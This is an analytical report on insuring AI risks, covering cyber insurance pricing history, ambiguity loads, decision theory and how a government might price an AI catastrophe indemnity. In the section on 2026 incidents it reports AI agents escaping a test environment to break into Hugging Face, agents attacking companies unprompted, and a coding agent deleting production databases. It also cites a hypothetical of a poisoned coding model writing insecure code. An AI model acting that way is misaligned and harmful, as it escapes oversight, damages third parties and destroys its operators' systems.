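Nearly all private insurance for AI risks covers ordinary failures, such as a chatbot's false promise or a biased hiring tool. Even ordinary losses can exceed a company's cover. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case. A catastrophe, such as an attack with an AI-designed weapon or the collapse of a power grid, could cost many times more. If the damage were $10 billion, OpenAI's reported cover would pay at most 3% of it.

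### One faulty model, thousands of claims

Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. A large share of businesses now rely on a few models, so the same fault may harm customers in unrelated industries.

An example from the reinsurer Gen Re shows why insurers deal with this through policy wording. In it, an insurer has 10,000 cyber policies, each with a $2 million limit, and charges an average premium of $15,000. About 200 customers a year each suffer an ordinary incident costing $250,000. These claims total $50 million, well within the $150 million the insurer collects in premiums.

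But 4,000 of the customers use the same AI coding assistant. If someone poisoned the underlying model so that it wrote insecure code, all 4,000 might claim their full limits, a total of $8 billion. Gen Re argues that nobody can estimate the probability of this, so no rate for it can be trusted. A sub-limit of $100,000 per policy for such events would reduce the largest possible loss to $400 million, or 267% of a year's premium, however likely the event is. Reinsurers that take a share of an insurer's cyber business often cap their own losses at around 300% of premium, so the insurer has good reason to stay within that figure.

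Gen Re gives no prices for the shared failure, but its example is enough to calculate some. Suppose experts' estimates of the annual chance of this failure range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and capital costs 10% a year. The table shows each cost divided among all 10,000 policies.

| Cover for a shared failure | Largest loss | Expected loss per policy, 1 in 10,000 | Expected loss per policy, 1 in 100 | Cost per policy of holding capital for the largest loss |
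|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full limits | $8 billion | $80 | $8,000 | $80,000 |
| $100,000 sub-limit | $400 million | $4 | $400 | $4,000 |
| Excluded | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The experts' disagreement would add $7,920 to the price of a policy with full limits, more than half the existing $15,000 premium. With the sub-limit it would add $396, which an insurer could charge without losing many customers.

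Capital matters even more. An insurer that has to survive a 1-in-200-year loss could ignore the shared failure, taken on its own, if every expert put its chance below 0.5% a year. But if one credible expert puts it at 1%, an insurer with α = 1 must hold the full $8 billion. At α = 0.5 it would still hold $4 billion, at a cost of $40,000 per policy. No customer would pay that on top of a $15,000 premium, so the experts' disagreement forces the insurer to reduce the cover.

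Gen Re somewhat overstates the case when it treats the probability as irrelevant to a capped risk. Cover under the sub-limit still has an expected loss, and an insurer that ignores it will undercharge if the pessimists are right. The cap keeps that mistake affordable for the insurer but leaves the customer with most of the risk, because a business that loses $2 million in the shared failure would recover only 5% of it.

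Lloyd's of London already requires standalone cyber policies to exclude losses from state-backed attacks, which, like AI failures, could hit many customers at once.

### When charging more does not work

A cap is less useful when customers know far more than the insurer about their own risk. Suppose half of a group of firms supervise their AI carefully, expect to lose $1,000 a year and would pay up to $3,000 for insurance. The other half are careless, expect to lose $9,000 and would pay up to $12,000. An insurer that cannot tell them apart calculates an average loss of $5,000. If it charges that, only the careless firms buy, and it loses $4,000 on each. Adding 25% for ambiguity raises the price to $6,250 and still leaves a loss of $2,750 per firm. The insurer breaks even only at $9,000, a price that in effect excludes the careful firms.

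Many AI underwriters may be in a similar position. A 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's market, cited by CSIS, found that insurers were often unsure whether a customer used AI and collected little data about it. In the early surveys, reinsurers tended to decline a risk when they could not judge the quality of the information.

In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, scored generative AI against nine standard criteria for insurability, and it failed three. CSIS gives two different lists of the three, but both include the largest possible loss and the customer knowing more about the risk than the insurer. The third is loss frequency in one list and average loss in the other. A load could compensate an insurer for a poorly known frequency or average, but it cannot fix the two problems that appear in both lists.

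To illustrate the problem with averages, CSIS cites losses ranging from the C$812 that Air Canada had to pay after its chatbot invented a discount to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. It attributes all of them to AI systems confidently generating false content. But the Anthropic case was about copyright, and in another of its examples, criminals used deepfakes to steal $25 million from the engineering firm Arup. An underwriter would price these as separate risks, each with a narrower range of losses.

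The same report reproduces a chart of 14 AI risks and eight types of insurance, in which 90 of the 112 combinations are excluded. This is weaker evidence that insurers are retreating from AI than it looks, because each type of policy covers only certain kinds of loss, so a similar chart for almost any technology would be mostly exclusions.

### How cyber insurers set their first prices

Cyber insurers also began with little data, and chose to charge for the risk. American insurers must file their policies and pricing formulas with state regulators. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined 235 sets of these filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California, dated 2007 to 2017. In 56 of them, the insurer explained where its prices came from.

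Many insurers admitted they lacked reliable loss data. Some used industry surveys or their underwriters' judgment, and others analysed their competitors' rates. One had received no claims in three years. Another used ten years of claims against people who manage pensions and trusts to estimate how losses would grow, because that insurance had similar limits and the insurer expected its own claims to develop similarly.

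Of the 69 separate pricing formulas, 19 charged a flat rate that ignored the customer's security. The other 50 adjusted a base rate, and 39 of those took account of answers to security questions. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, a set of slides by Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues on the same research, shows how one flat rate worked. The insurer assumed a 0.20% chance of a computer attack costing $49,800, for an expected loss of $99.60. It set aside 35% of the premium as a "profit load", which gave a price of $153. The formula had no separate item for ambiguity, although the insurer may have allowed for it by choosing a high frequency or cost.

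When insurers copy competitors' rates, a market can look more certain than it is. If five insurers base their rates on a sixth's, all six prices depend on one estimate, and any mistake in it will affect them all. Cyber prices still varied widely. *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution* (Woods, Moore and Simpson, 2021) found that base premiums for liability cover in 26 Californian filings ranged from $1,196 to $21,084, though the policies were not identical. Only three insurers had updated the price of the same product. One cut it by more than 40% after nine years, one cut it sharply in 2018, and one raised it slightly.

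### What happened when the claims arrived

Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment to release it, then tested these prices. According to Leader's Edge's *Ransoming the Insurance Industry*, American cyber insurers paid out an average of 48% of their premiums in claims in 2018 and 2019, and 73% in 2020. In response, they raised prices steeply, and some halved the amount they would pay for ransomware.

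| Period | Claims as a share of premiums | Price change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2019 | 48% | |
| 2020 | 73% | |
| 2021 | 68% | +96% (third quarter) |
| 2022 | 43% | +110% (first quarter) |
| January 2023 | | +10% |
| First quarter of 2024 | | −12% (large British clients) |

The claims figures for 2021 and 2022 come from the rating agency Fitch, as reported in ProgramBusiness's *U.S. Cyber Premiums Soared 51% to $7.2B in 2022*. The price changes come from Marsh, and those for 2022 and 2023 appeared in Bloomberg's *Cyber insurance is back from the brink after ransomware's onslaught* (2023). Dyson (2024) reported the later fall.

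A price rise of 52% would have been enough to bring the 2020 ratio back to 48%, if claims had stayed the same. Insurers raised prices considerably more than that, but the excess was not necessarily an ambiguity load, because claims were still growing. The association of state insurance regulators (NAIC 2022) reported that cyber premiums rose by 75.3% in 2021, yet the 20 largest groups paid out almost the same share of premiums in claims as the year before. Ransomware payments then fell by 40% in 2022, which would have improved insurers' results even at the old prices. A Marsh executive quoted in The Record's *After a sharp rise, cyber insurance rates show signs of stabilizing* said insurers had imposed triple-digit increases "regardless of loss history". Like the reinsurers after Hurricane Andrew, they may have been short of capital as well as worried about the risk.

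Fitch reported in April 2026 that cyber insurance prices had continued to fall in the previous year while the number of policies grew by about 34%, according to Rough Notes.

Cyber insurers could guess the price of frequent, limited losses and correct it later. The same method could work for ordinary AI failures. In Gen Re's example, an insurer that expects 200 incidents a year and gets 300 will know within a year that its price is too low. The method does not work for a catastrophe such as a failure of the shared model, because a year without claims is almost no evidence about the risk, and the first claim could bankrupt the insurer.

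### After the AI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their controlled environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their agents had attacked companies without direct instructions. Within days of the OpenAI disclosure, insurance experts warned that such attacks could make cyber claims more frequent (Snape, 2026, *Agentic AI attacks could drive higher cyber claim frequency, experts warn*).

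By late August, insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their cyber policies, mostly to clarify the wording, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*. Cyber policies are usually written for cases in which someone gains unauthorised access, but a company may deliberately give an agent access to its network. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS Software used valid credentials to delete the company's production databases in nine seconds. Under many policies it is unclear whether that counts as an insured event.

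The victim of an escaped AI agent is in a better position to claim on insurance than the agent's operator. *When AI Goes Rogue* (December 2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, concludes that a victim like Hugging Face could probably still claim on its cyber policy, because AI exclusions that would prevent this are not yet common. The operator's cyber policy might not pay for damage the agent did to others. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* reports that underwriters have begun to distinguish supervised AI from fully autonomous systems, and predicts that customers with weak controls will face restrictions, exclusions or higher premiums.

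The incidents caused no reported damage, so they produced no claims for estimating costs. But they showed that an agent could break into another company unprompted. That is a reason to raise the estimated probability of a loss, and therefore the price, even without an ambiguity load.

### Limits in the billions

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, is more optimistic. It argues that insurers could offer explicit AI cover with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030, but only if the whole industry coordinates. It calls for incident data, catastrophe models, standards, better contracts, risk selection, pricing, monitoring and claims management. It cites Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products for safety, as one precedent.

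Several of these measures would address the reasons insurers now refuse coverage. Shared incident data would give underwriters a base rate for ordinary failures, and monitoring would help them tell careful customers from careless ones. Catastrophe models are less certain to help, since hurricane modellers still disagree widely after decades of work with far more data than exist for AI.

The date is ambitious. After six decades, the nuclear pools' limit was only $450 million. Cyber insurance began in the late 1990s, and some 20 years later customers in certain industries could combine policies from several insurers to get $200 million or $300 million of coverage. GovAI itself warns that AI agents' capabilities are improving faster than their reliability, and that their rapid development will make past claims a poor guide to future losses.

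Coordination would also have to attract capital. If capital costs 10% a year, an insurer that held the full $1 billion behind a $1 billion policy would pay $100 million a year for it, and it could not safely hold much less if most of its customers depended on the same model. Higher limits may therefore depend on customers using a wider variety of models, or on insurers continuing to exclude shared failures while raising limits for other losses.

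GovAI proposes separate arrangements for catastrophes, including attacks with chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over an AI system. Developers might form a mutual insurer, which would spread losses among them as reactor operators share the cost of an accident. Catastrophe bonds could bring in outside investors, but buyers of hurricane bonds rely on a modelled expected loss, and investors do not yet trust models of AI losses in the same way. GovAI also suggests special liability rules and government backstops. A government could offer a backstop before anyone agreed on the probabilities, but it would still have to decide what to charge for it.

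## Whether a government should charge for disagreement

A government that indemnifies AI developers could charge them only the expected loss, averaged across the experts' estimates. A private insurer would probably add a load, an extra charge, because the experts disagree. The government should add one only if it has its own reason to, and the effect a load might have on developers is a stronger reason than a dislike of the unknown.

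### The sure-thing principle

Savage's axioms include the sure-thing principle. If two options give the same result in some circumstance, a choice between them should not depend on what that result is. For example, someone choosing between two policies that both pay $100 if it snows can compare only what they pay if it doesn't.

The second urn in Ellsberg's 1961 article shows how ordinary preferences violate this. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. The table gives the prizes for four bets and each bet's lowest and highest average prize across all possible mixtures.

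| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 | $0 | $66.67 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 | $33.33 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 | $66.67 | $66.67 |

Most people prefer A to B and D to C. But C is A with a $100 prize on yellow added, and D is B with the same prize added, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D. No probabilities fit the usual choices, because preferring A to B implies that red is more likely than black, and preferring D to C implies the opposite.

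In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the maxmin rule, which permits both choices. The decision maker uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one and ranks options by what *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls their "minimal expected utility" over the set. A bettor who follows the rule looks at the "lowest average" column and picks A over B and D over C.

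An insurer selling these bets as policies would use the last column instead and charge $33.33 for A and $66.67 for B, even if it thought black and yellow equally common on average. The extra $33.33 for B is an ambiguity load. Like Bradley's rule, maxmin applies caution to the whole price, not only to the capital.

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, defend such behaviour. Savage's axioms make a person's choices consistent with one another, but they don't specify where the probabilities should come from. Without information, any choice of starting probabilities is arbitrary, and Gilboa and colleagues think it more rational to admit this than to pretend otherwise. They see rationality as a compromise between consistency and justification. They also find the axioms more compelling when the possible states are given in the problem,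 as with draws from an urn, than when an analyst has to construct them. An analyst would have to construct the list of ways an AI system might cause a catastrophe, so probabilities assigned to them are harder to defend.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2009) calls a decision objectively rational if the person making it can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if nobody can convince that person that it is wrong. For the $10 million policy at the start of this report, one expert puts the chance of a loss at 0.2% and the other at 1.8%. A fee above $180,000 covers the expected loss whichever expert is right, so selling at that price is objectively rational. Below $20,000, the fee falls short whichever expert is right, so refusing to sell is objectively rational. Between those fees, an insurer that follows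 maxmin refuses to sell, which is subjectively rational because nobody can prove that the refusal is wrong.

The distinction suits a government, which has to justify its fee to people who trust different experts. But it doesn't favour the upper end of the range, because a developer who believes the optimist can object to a fee of $180,000 just as well as a taxpayer who believes the pessimist can object to one of $100,000.

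### Changing plans and refusing information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* that treating Ellsberg's choices as rational leads to behaviour most economists would find absurd, such as letting irrelevant past costs affect a decision or refusing useful information.

The urn with 90 balls can produce both. Suppose a bettor who follows maxmin has chosen D over C. Someone then draws a ball and offers to tell her whether it is yellow, after which she may switch bets. If the ball is yellow, C and D both pay $100. If it isn't, C pays on red and D pays on black. She now puts the chance of red between one third and 1, and the chance of black between zero and two thirds. Following maxmin, she switches to C.

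Before hearing anything, she valued D at $66.67 and C at $33.33, so if she foresees that the news will make her switch from D to C, she should be willing to pay up to $33.33 not to hear it. She could avoid this by sticking to D, but then her choice between red and black would depend on a prize for yellow that she can no longer win, which is like letting a sunk cost affect the decision. Someone who assigns one probability to each colour never has this problem.

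A government that priced by maxmin could have the same problem. Suppose half of AI systems have internet access, and two experts agree that the average system has a 1% chance of causing a $100 million loss. One expert thinks that only connected systems are dangerous, with a 2% chance of a loss, and the other thinks that only unconnected ones are. If the government does not know which kind a developer has, it charges $1 million. Once it finds out, the experts' estimates range from zero to 2% and the fee rises to $2 million, whichever kind the system is. The developer would therefore have good reason not to disclose whether its system has internet access. A fee based on the average of the two estimates would stay at $1 million.

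Al-Najjar and Weinstein also explain Ellsberg's results without changing the standard theory. In real life, a person who offers a bet with hidden odds may have rigged them, so people learn to avoid such bets and then misapply the lesson in experiments. For an AI indemnity, the suspicion might be justified, because a developer knows more than the government about its own systems and can make them more or less safe. But a government that suspects this can give more weight to the higher estimates, which raises the expected loss without a separate load.

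The critique provoked several replies, and *Decision theory under uncertainty* (Etner, Jeleva and Tallon, 2009) cites the critique as an example of the field's "hot debates". One reply was that Ellsberg's urns are too narrow a test, because reasonable people facing real decisions may have good grounds for being sensitive to ambiguity. It also defended the theories as explanations of economic behaviour, but a theory can explain what people do without showing that they should do it. Another possible answer is that a planner who foresees a change of mind can commit to the original plan. A government could do this by publishing its fee formula in advance.

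In *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein concede that the standard approach does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. This is a large concession when the beliefs concern events with no record. The debate therefore allows that an individual can dislike ambiguity without being irrational. It gives a government much less justification for charging developers extra, since officials would be acting on a preference that developers and taxpayers may not share.

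Maxmin has a further difficulty with public indemnities. A private insurer avoids a loss by refusing to cover the risk, but if a government refuses, the accident can still happen, and victims bear whatever the developer cannot pay. The fee only moves money from the developer to the Treasury. Unless it changes how developers behave, the country's total harm stays the same under every expert's estimate, so maxmin sets no minimum fee for a planner who wants the best worst case for the whole country. It adds a load for disagreement only if the Treasury protects its own balance as a company must.

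### Capital and rivals

A private insurer has to hold capital before an accident, whereas a state can tax or borrow afterwards, and no regulator requires the state to be able to survive a 1-in-200-year loss.

Government backing still has a cost. The Actuarial Standards Board, in *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 30* (1997), tells American actuaries that the capital behind a risk has an opportunity cost whatever its source. For governments, Hanson, Scharfstein and Sunderam, in *Fiscal Risk and the Portfolio of Government Programs*, attribute the cost to taxation, which discourages some useful work and investment. If raising a dollar of tax costs the economy an additional 30 cents, a $10 billion payout costs $13 billion in total. At a 1% chance a year, the expected payout is $100 million and the expected tax cost is $30 million, so an annual fee of $130 million would be reasonable.

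The $30 million is the public equivalent of a capital load. This tax cost depends on the average probability and the size of the bill, so it would be the same if one expert said 0.2% and the other 1.8%. Very large bills probably cost more per dollar because they require higher tax rates, but that is true whether or not the experts agree.

A government can also pay an insurer's loads itself when it buys reinsurance. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of federal programmes for Congress, describes contracts in which reinsurers reimburse the government for part of its catastrophic losses above a very high deductible. If the government bought such a contract to cover an AI indemnity, the reinsurers' price might well include an ambiguity load, and the government could fairly pass that cost on to developers.

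The winner's curse does not carry over if the government is the only seller of cover and developers cannot opt out.

### When taxpayers can ignore risk

Correlation is harder to dismiss. In 1970 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind proved that a government can sometimes ignore a project's risk and count only its average outcome. According to Baumstark and Gollier, the outcome must be independent of the risks to the economy as a whole, and a large population must share it.

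The proof needs only a little algebra. A person facing a small risk with variance V would pay about ½ × A × V to be rid of it, where A measures how much the person dislikes risk. If n taxpayers share a loss X equally, each bears X/n, which has a variance of Var(X)/n². Adding up what all n would pay gives

total cost of risk = n × ½ × A × Var(X)/n² = ½ × A × Var(X)/n

As n grows, the total shrinks towards zero. A $10 billion loss shared among 100 million taxpayers costs each $100, and hardly anyone would pay much more than the expected loss to avoid a small chance of losing $100.

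The result depends on the loss being small relative to incomes. People tend to dislike a given dollar risk less when they are richer, so economists often write A as γ divided by income, where γ is the same for everyone. The total cost of risk then becomes ½ × γ × Var(X) divided by national income. This approximation fails for very large losses, but if γ is 2, a common choice, and everyone loses the same fraction f of income with probability p, there is an exact answer:

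amount taxpayers would pay = expected loss ÷ (1 − f + p × f)

The table applies this to a country with a national income of $20 trillion and a 1% annual chance of a loss.

| Loss | Share of national income | Expected loss | Taxpayers would pay | Multiple of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.05% | $100 million | $100.05 million | 1.0005 |
| $2 trillion | 10% | $20 billion | $22.2 billion | 1.11 |
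| $10 trillion | 50% | $100 billion | $198 billion | 1.98 |
| $18 trillion | 90% | $180 billion | $1.65 trillion | 9.2 |

Arrow and Lind's answer is almost exactly right for a $10 billion accident. For an accident that destroys half of national income, a fee equal to the expected loss would be about half of what taxpayers would pay to escape the risk. Such an accident also violates the other condition, because it is itself an economic collapse.

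Even for smaller accidents, the fee may need to exceed the expected loss if they tend to coincide with bad times. With γ at 2, an extra dollar is worth 56% more to people whose incomes have fallen by 20%. But if serious AI accidents mostly happened after AI had raised incomes by 25%, an extra dollar would be worth 36% less, and the fee could be lower than the expected loss.

None of these adjustments is an ambiguity load, because the formula contains only the average probability. As with the computer warranties, disagreement matters only when the same error affects several indemnities. Suppose the government promises $50 billion to each of ten developers, and one expert puts each developer's annual chance of an accident at 0.2% while the other puts it at 1.8%. The expected loss is $5 billion a year. Under the approximate formula, the cost of risk would be about $12.4 million if the experts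 agreed. Their disagreement adds about $0.7 million, which is hardly worth collecting.

Economists still disagree about how far Arrow and Lind's result applies. *Governmental Risk Taking Under Market Imperfections* (Falkenheim, 2021) describes a long-running dispute over whether governments should price risk as markets do or act as if they were neutral towards it. Falkenheim points out that some people who bear a government's risks cannot take part in markets, because they have no money to invest or have not been born yet. Unlike a private insurer, a government can share a disaster loss with future taxpayers by borrowing after the disaster. This strengthens the case for charging less than a private insurer would, at least for losses that leave those taxpayers able to pay.

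### Expected cost or fair value

The United States government already prices its loans and loan guarantees both with and without a charge for market risk, the tendency of losses to occur when the whole economy is doing badly. The method set by the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990 (FCRA) leaves the charge out. An agency estimates the average payments and losses, then converts them to present value at the interest rate on Treasury securities. The fair-value method uses the same projected payments but adds the charge. The Act does not govern liability indemnities, but an AI scheme would face the same choice.

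If a guarantee costs the government $10 in a recession and nothing otherwise, and recessions happen one year in five, its average cost is $2 a year. The argument in CBO's *Measuring the Cost of Government Activities That Involve Financial Risk* for counting more than the average cost is that deficits are more burdensome in a weak economy, when incomes are low. If a dollar spent in a recession counts as $1.50, the guarantee's fair value is $3.

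Now suppose the experts disagree about the loss in a recession, with one expecting $5 and the other $15. If both deserve equal weight, the average cost is still $2 and the fair value still $3. Fair value therefore includes an extra charge because the loss comes in a recession, but none because the experts disagree.

The difference can be large for a real programme. CBO's *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027* covers subsidised Stafford loans, which go to undergraduates and charge no interest while they study. For borrowers on fixed repayment plans, it estimates that the government will lose 12.4% of what it lends by the FCRA method and 22.5% at fair value. CBO gets the fair-value figure by multiplying projected default losses by a factor that represents the compensation investors require for market risk.

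| Federal credit issued in 2027 | Cost by FCRA method | Cost at fair value |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidised Stafford loans, fixed repayment | 12.4% of amount lent | 22.5% of amount lent |
| All student loans | $3.6 billion | $13.7 billion |
| Housing department loans and guarantees | saves $8.7 billion | $8.1 billion |
| All commercial loans and guarantees | $0.2 billion | $19.0 billion |
| All programmes | saves $15.3 billion | $51.9 billion |

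The added charge is uncertain. When CBO varied its factors for student loans by moderate amounts, the fair-value cost of the whole category ranged from $10.0 billion to $17.5 billion. CBO also warns that analysts may misjudge the charge where the market has few comparable assets, and there are hardly any assets comparable to an AI indemnity.

CBO defines the charge as compensation for market risk, but it also describes fair value as the price in a competitive market. The two give similar prices for a mortgage guarantee but very different ones for hurricane cover, because investors have charged several times the expected loss even though hurricanes have little to do with the economy. An official who used an insurer's quote for AI risks as the fair value would include that insurer's capital load and any ambiguity load. An official who charged only for market risk might set a price near the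 expected loss.

CBO considers fair value the more comprehensive measure but makes no recommendation. The National Taxpayers Union, an advocacy group, argues for fair value in *Hidden Liabilities*. By its figures, in 2023 dollars, the FCRA method showed a saving of $41.1 billion in 2023, a cost of $10.9 billion in 2024 and a saving again by 2026, while fair value showed a cost of at least $48 billion every year. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Credit Programs* notes that switching to fair value could make federal credit more expensive for borrowers. *Fair Value Budgeting* (2021), a CBO working paper, reports that some analysts also object on conceptual and practical grounds. One obvious difficulty is that the government does not expect to pay out the charge for market risk, so a programme that collected it would usually make a profit over many years.

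For AI, the size of the loss is a better guide to the fee than disagreement among experts. For losses below a few hundred billion dollars, the American government can soundly base its fee on the expected cost plus the cost of raising taxes. For larger losses, taxpayers have a reason to want a higher fee, but the increase would be a charge for risk rather than for disagreement.

### What actuaries may add

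An actuary asked to set the indemnity fee would most obviously put an uncertainty charge in the contingency provision. Until the 1970s, American insurers commonly added a standard provision for profit and contingencies, 2.5% for workers' compensation and 5% for most other insurance. In 1997 the Actuarial Standards Board set stricter terms and defined a rate as an estimate of the expected value of future costs. Under this standard, an actuary should add a contingency provision only if they expect the estimates to differ from average actual costs and cannot close the gap by changing another part of the calculation. The provision does not measure how variable the results are, and the insurer should not expect to earn it as profit.

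A bias would pass this test, but general uncertainty does not. For the $10 million policy, an actuary who pools the two estimates geometrically gets 0.6%, or an expected loss of $60,000. If the experts deserve equal weight, the average cost is $100,000, and the premium will fall short by an average of $40,000 a year. The actuary should switch to arithmetic pooling or, failing that, add a $40,000 contingency provision. Either change raises the premium to $100,000, so the experts' disagreement no longer causes a shortfall.

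The Actuarial Standards Board has been rewriting the rule. Its first draft, *Profit Margins and Contingency Provisions in Property/Casualty Risk Transfer and Risk Retention* (2024), gave the example of a model that does not adequately capture the largest losses. The second draft, *Proposed Revision of Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 30* (2025), is broader and defines the contingency provision as one for "anticipated shortfalls related to model or parameter risk". Parameter risk is the risk that an input such as the accident rate is wrong, and model risk is the risk that the model's whole structure is wrong. The draft separates both from process risk, the chance variation in losses that would remain even if the model were perfect. An appendix, which is not part of the standard, adds that a provision may be appropriate when the estimated costs are significantly uncertain.

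The draft still refers to anticipated shortfalls and still does not expect the provision to become profit, even though its wording seems to permit an ambiguity load. A load added to a correctly averaged expected loss becomes profit on average, so it fits better in the profit provision. When setting that provision, which can be zero or negative, actuaries may consider the cost of capital, the insurer's tolerance for risk and whether the insurer is a government programme.

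The draft would also let an actuary aim for something other than the average, such as the high end of a reasonable range, if this suits the purpose of the estimate. A government that wanted a load could therefore ask for a high estimate and say so openly. The standard would permit this choice but not justify it. It would also require the actuary to check whether different loads overlap, which would help with the duplication that worried Kunreuther and colleagues.

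Comments on the draft closed on 1 July 2026, but in September the American Academy of Actuaries' page, *Proposed Revision of Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 30* (2025), still listed it as open for comment. The older definition of a rate has determined defenders. In December 2020 the Casualty Actuarial Society withdrew its statement of ratemaking principles, on which the 1997 standard relies. Carrier Management (2021) reports that the society reinstated the statement the following May under pressure from actuaries who work for regulators and consumers.

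Even where a contingency provision is allowed, a new indemnity would lack the usual evidence for it, since actuaries often compare past profits with the profits built into past rates. For extreme events, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Treatment of Catastrophe or Extreme Event Losses in Future Cost Estimates* (2024), also a draft, suggests working through scenarios when historical data are insufficient, and comparing several models when none is mature. Both steps could change the estimated expected loss and show how little is known, but neither determines how much to charge for that ignorance.

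### Over-deterrence and disclosure

The remaining argument for a load concerns the developers. Economists since Arthur Pigou have argued that a charge on a harmful activity should equal the harm it does to others. Suppose a project has the same value to its developer and to society, $1.2 million a year, before counting an expected harm of $1 million. At a fee of $1 million, the developer goes ahead and society gains $200,000. A 50% ambiguity load raises the fee to $1.5 million, so the developer cancels the project and society loses that gain.

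If an indemnity's payouts omit some harms, such as damage for which no court would award compensation, the fee should include an estimate of those harms. An ambiguity load would be a poor substitute, because the size of those harms has no particular connection with how much experts disagree about accidents.

Developers may also leave a voluntary scheme, though the load is seldom the main reason. For example, a firm might have $5 billion in assets and a 0.1% annual chance of causing $100 billion of damage. If the government offers to pay everything above $1 billion, the expected payout is $99 million a year, but most of it protects victims. An accident would bankrupt the firm without the indemnity, costing it $5 billion, and would cost it $1 billion with the indemnity. The indemnity therefore saves the firm only $4 billion in an accident, or $4 million a year on average. The firm would refuse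 to pay $99 million, let alone $148.5 million with a 50% load. A government that wants to charge even the expected loss will probably have to make the scheme compulsory. Developers could then escape a load only by moving abroad or abandoning projects.

The case for charging for disagreement is that the load could fall when a developer supplies evidence. Suppose experts put the chance of a $100 million loss at either 0.1% or 1.9%, with equal weight, and an independent audit costing $100,000 would show which is right. If the fee equals the expected loss, the developer pays $1 million without the audit. After the audit it would pay either $100,000 or $1.9 million, with equal odds. The average fee is still $1 million, so the audit would leave the developer $100,000 worse off on average.

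If the load is a quarter of the gap between the average and the highest estimate, the fee starts at $1,225,000. The audit leaves only one estimate, so it removes the $225,000 load whatever it finds. After paying for the audit, the developer saves $125,000 on average. The load therefore gives the developer a reason to commission the audit, whatever anyone's attitude to ambiguity, and its proper size depends on how much it costs to produce useful evidence.

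Property insurance gives a partial precedent. *Mitigation in Rating Plans and Wildfire Risk Models Initial Statement of Reasons* (2022), from California's insurance regulator, notes that higher wildfire risk generally means a higher premium and that some owners take steps to reduce the risk. Lower premiums would reward those owners for making a fire less damaging, which reduces the expected loss. An audit that narrows the range of estimates may leave the expected loss unchanged, so a discount for evidence has to come from reducing a separate load.

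A developer that already knows the answer is different, because it will volunteer only good news. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that a buyer should treat a seller's silence as a bad sign if the seller could cheaply prove that its product was good. Similarly, a government could give the higher estimate more weight for any developer that withheld its test results. In the example, putting three-quarters of the weight on the 1.9% estimate would raise the fee to $1.45 million. The increase reflects a change of belief and includes no ambiguity load, but it gives a developer with good news a stronger reason to disclose than the load did. This works badly if honest developers cannot prove that they are safe, because the government would then penalise them for lacking a test that does not exist.

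A load for evidence also invites manipulation. Developers could hire experts known to agree, or commission several studies and submit the most reassuring. The government would have to choose the auditors itself and require developers to register each study before the results came in. It would also have to avoid the maxmin formula, because under that formula a developer's honest answer can raise its fee whatever the answer is, as with the connected and unconnected systems.

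The load should apply only to questions that a developer can investigate, much as an insurer can inspect the roofs in Dominica. A developer can let outsiders test its safeguards and examine its incident records, but it cannot settle on its own whether much more capable systems would escape human control. Charging it for experts' disagreement on that question would not produce evidence any sooner, and the government could do more by spending some of the fees on research.

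## A worked premium for an AI indemnity

To price an AI indemnity, a government must estimate the probability of a kind of loss that has never happened. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes surveying experts, including the developers who would pay the fee, and rewarding them for honest answers. Published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe differ so widely that the choice of pricing method can change the premium more than fiftyfold.

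### A fee for each training run

A large enough catastrophe would cost more than any developer or insurer could pay, so the threat of a lawsuit gives developers too little reason to be careful. Trout proposes a compulsory scheme, the AI Disaster Insurance Program. Any developer training a model above a certain size would pay a fee for each training run, and the government would cover any resulting disasters. An agency such as the Department of Homeland Security would estimate the harm various disasters would do, and the survey would supply their probabilities. Trout suggests repeating the survey about once a year and keeping the fee scale fixed in between.

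Trout points out that a reactor operator could lower the old nuclear indemnity fee only by designing a smaller reactor. His own fee may have a similar weakness, because it would depend on "effective compute", the number of calculations used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. His sample survey question is about any AI trained with a given amount of effective compute. Unless the survey also covered individual developers, a careful firm would pay as much as a careless one that used the same amount.

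The legal scholar Gabriel Weil had suggested another remedy, in which courts award extra damages for small accidents that resemble uninsurable ones. Trout objects that such accidents may be hard to find and that juries would judge the resemblance inconsistently. Developers might also decide that hiring good lawyers was a more reliable investment than improving safety.

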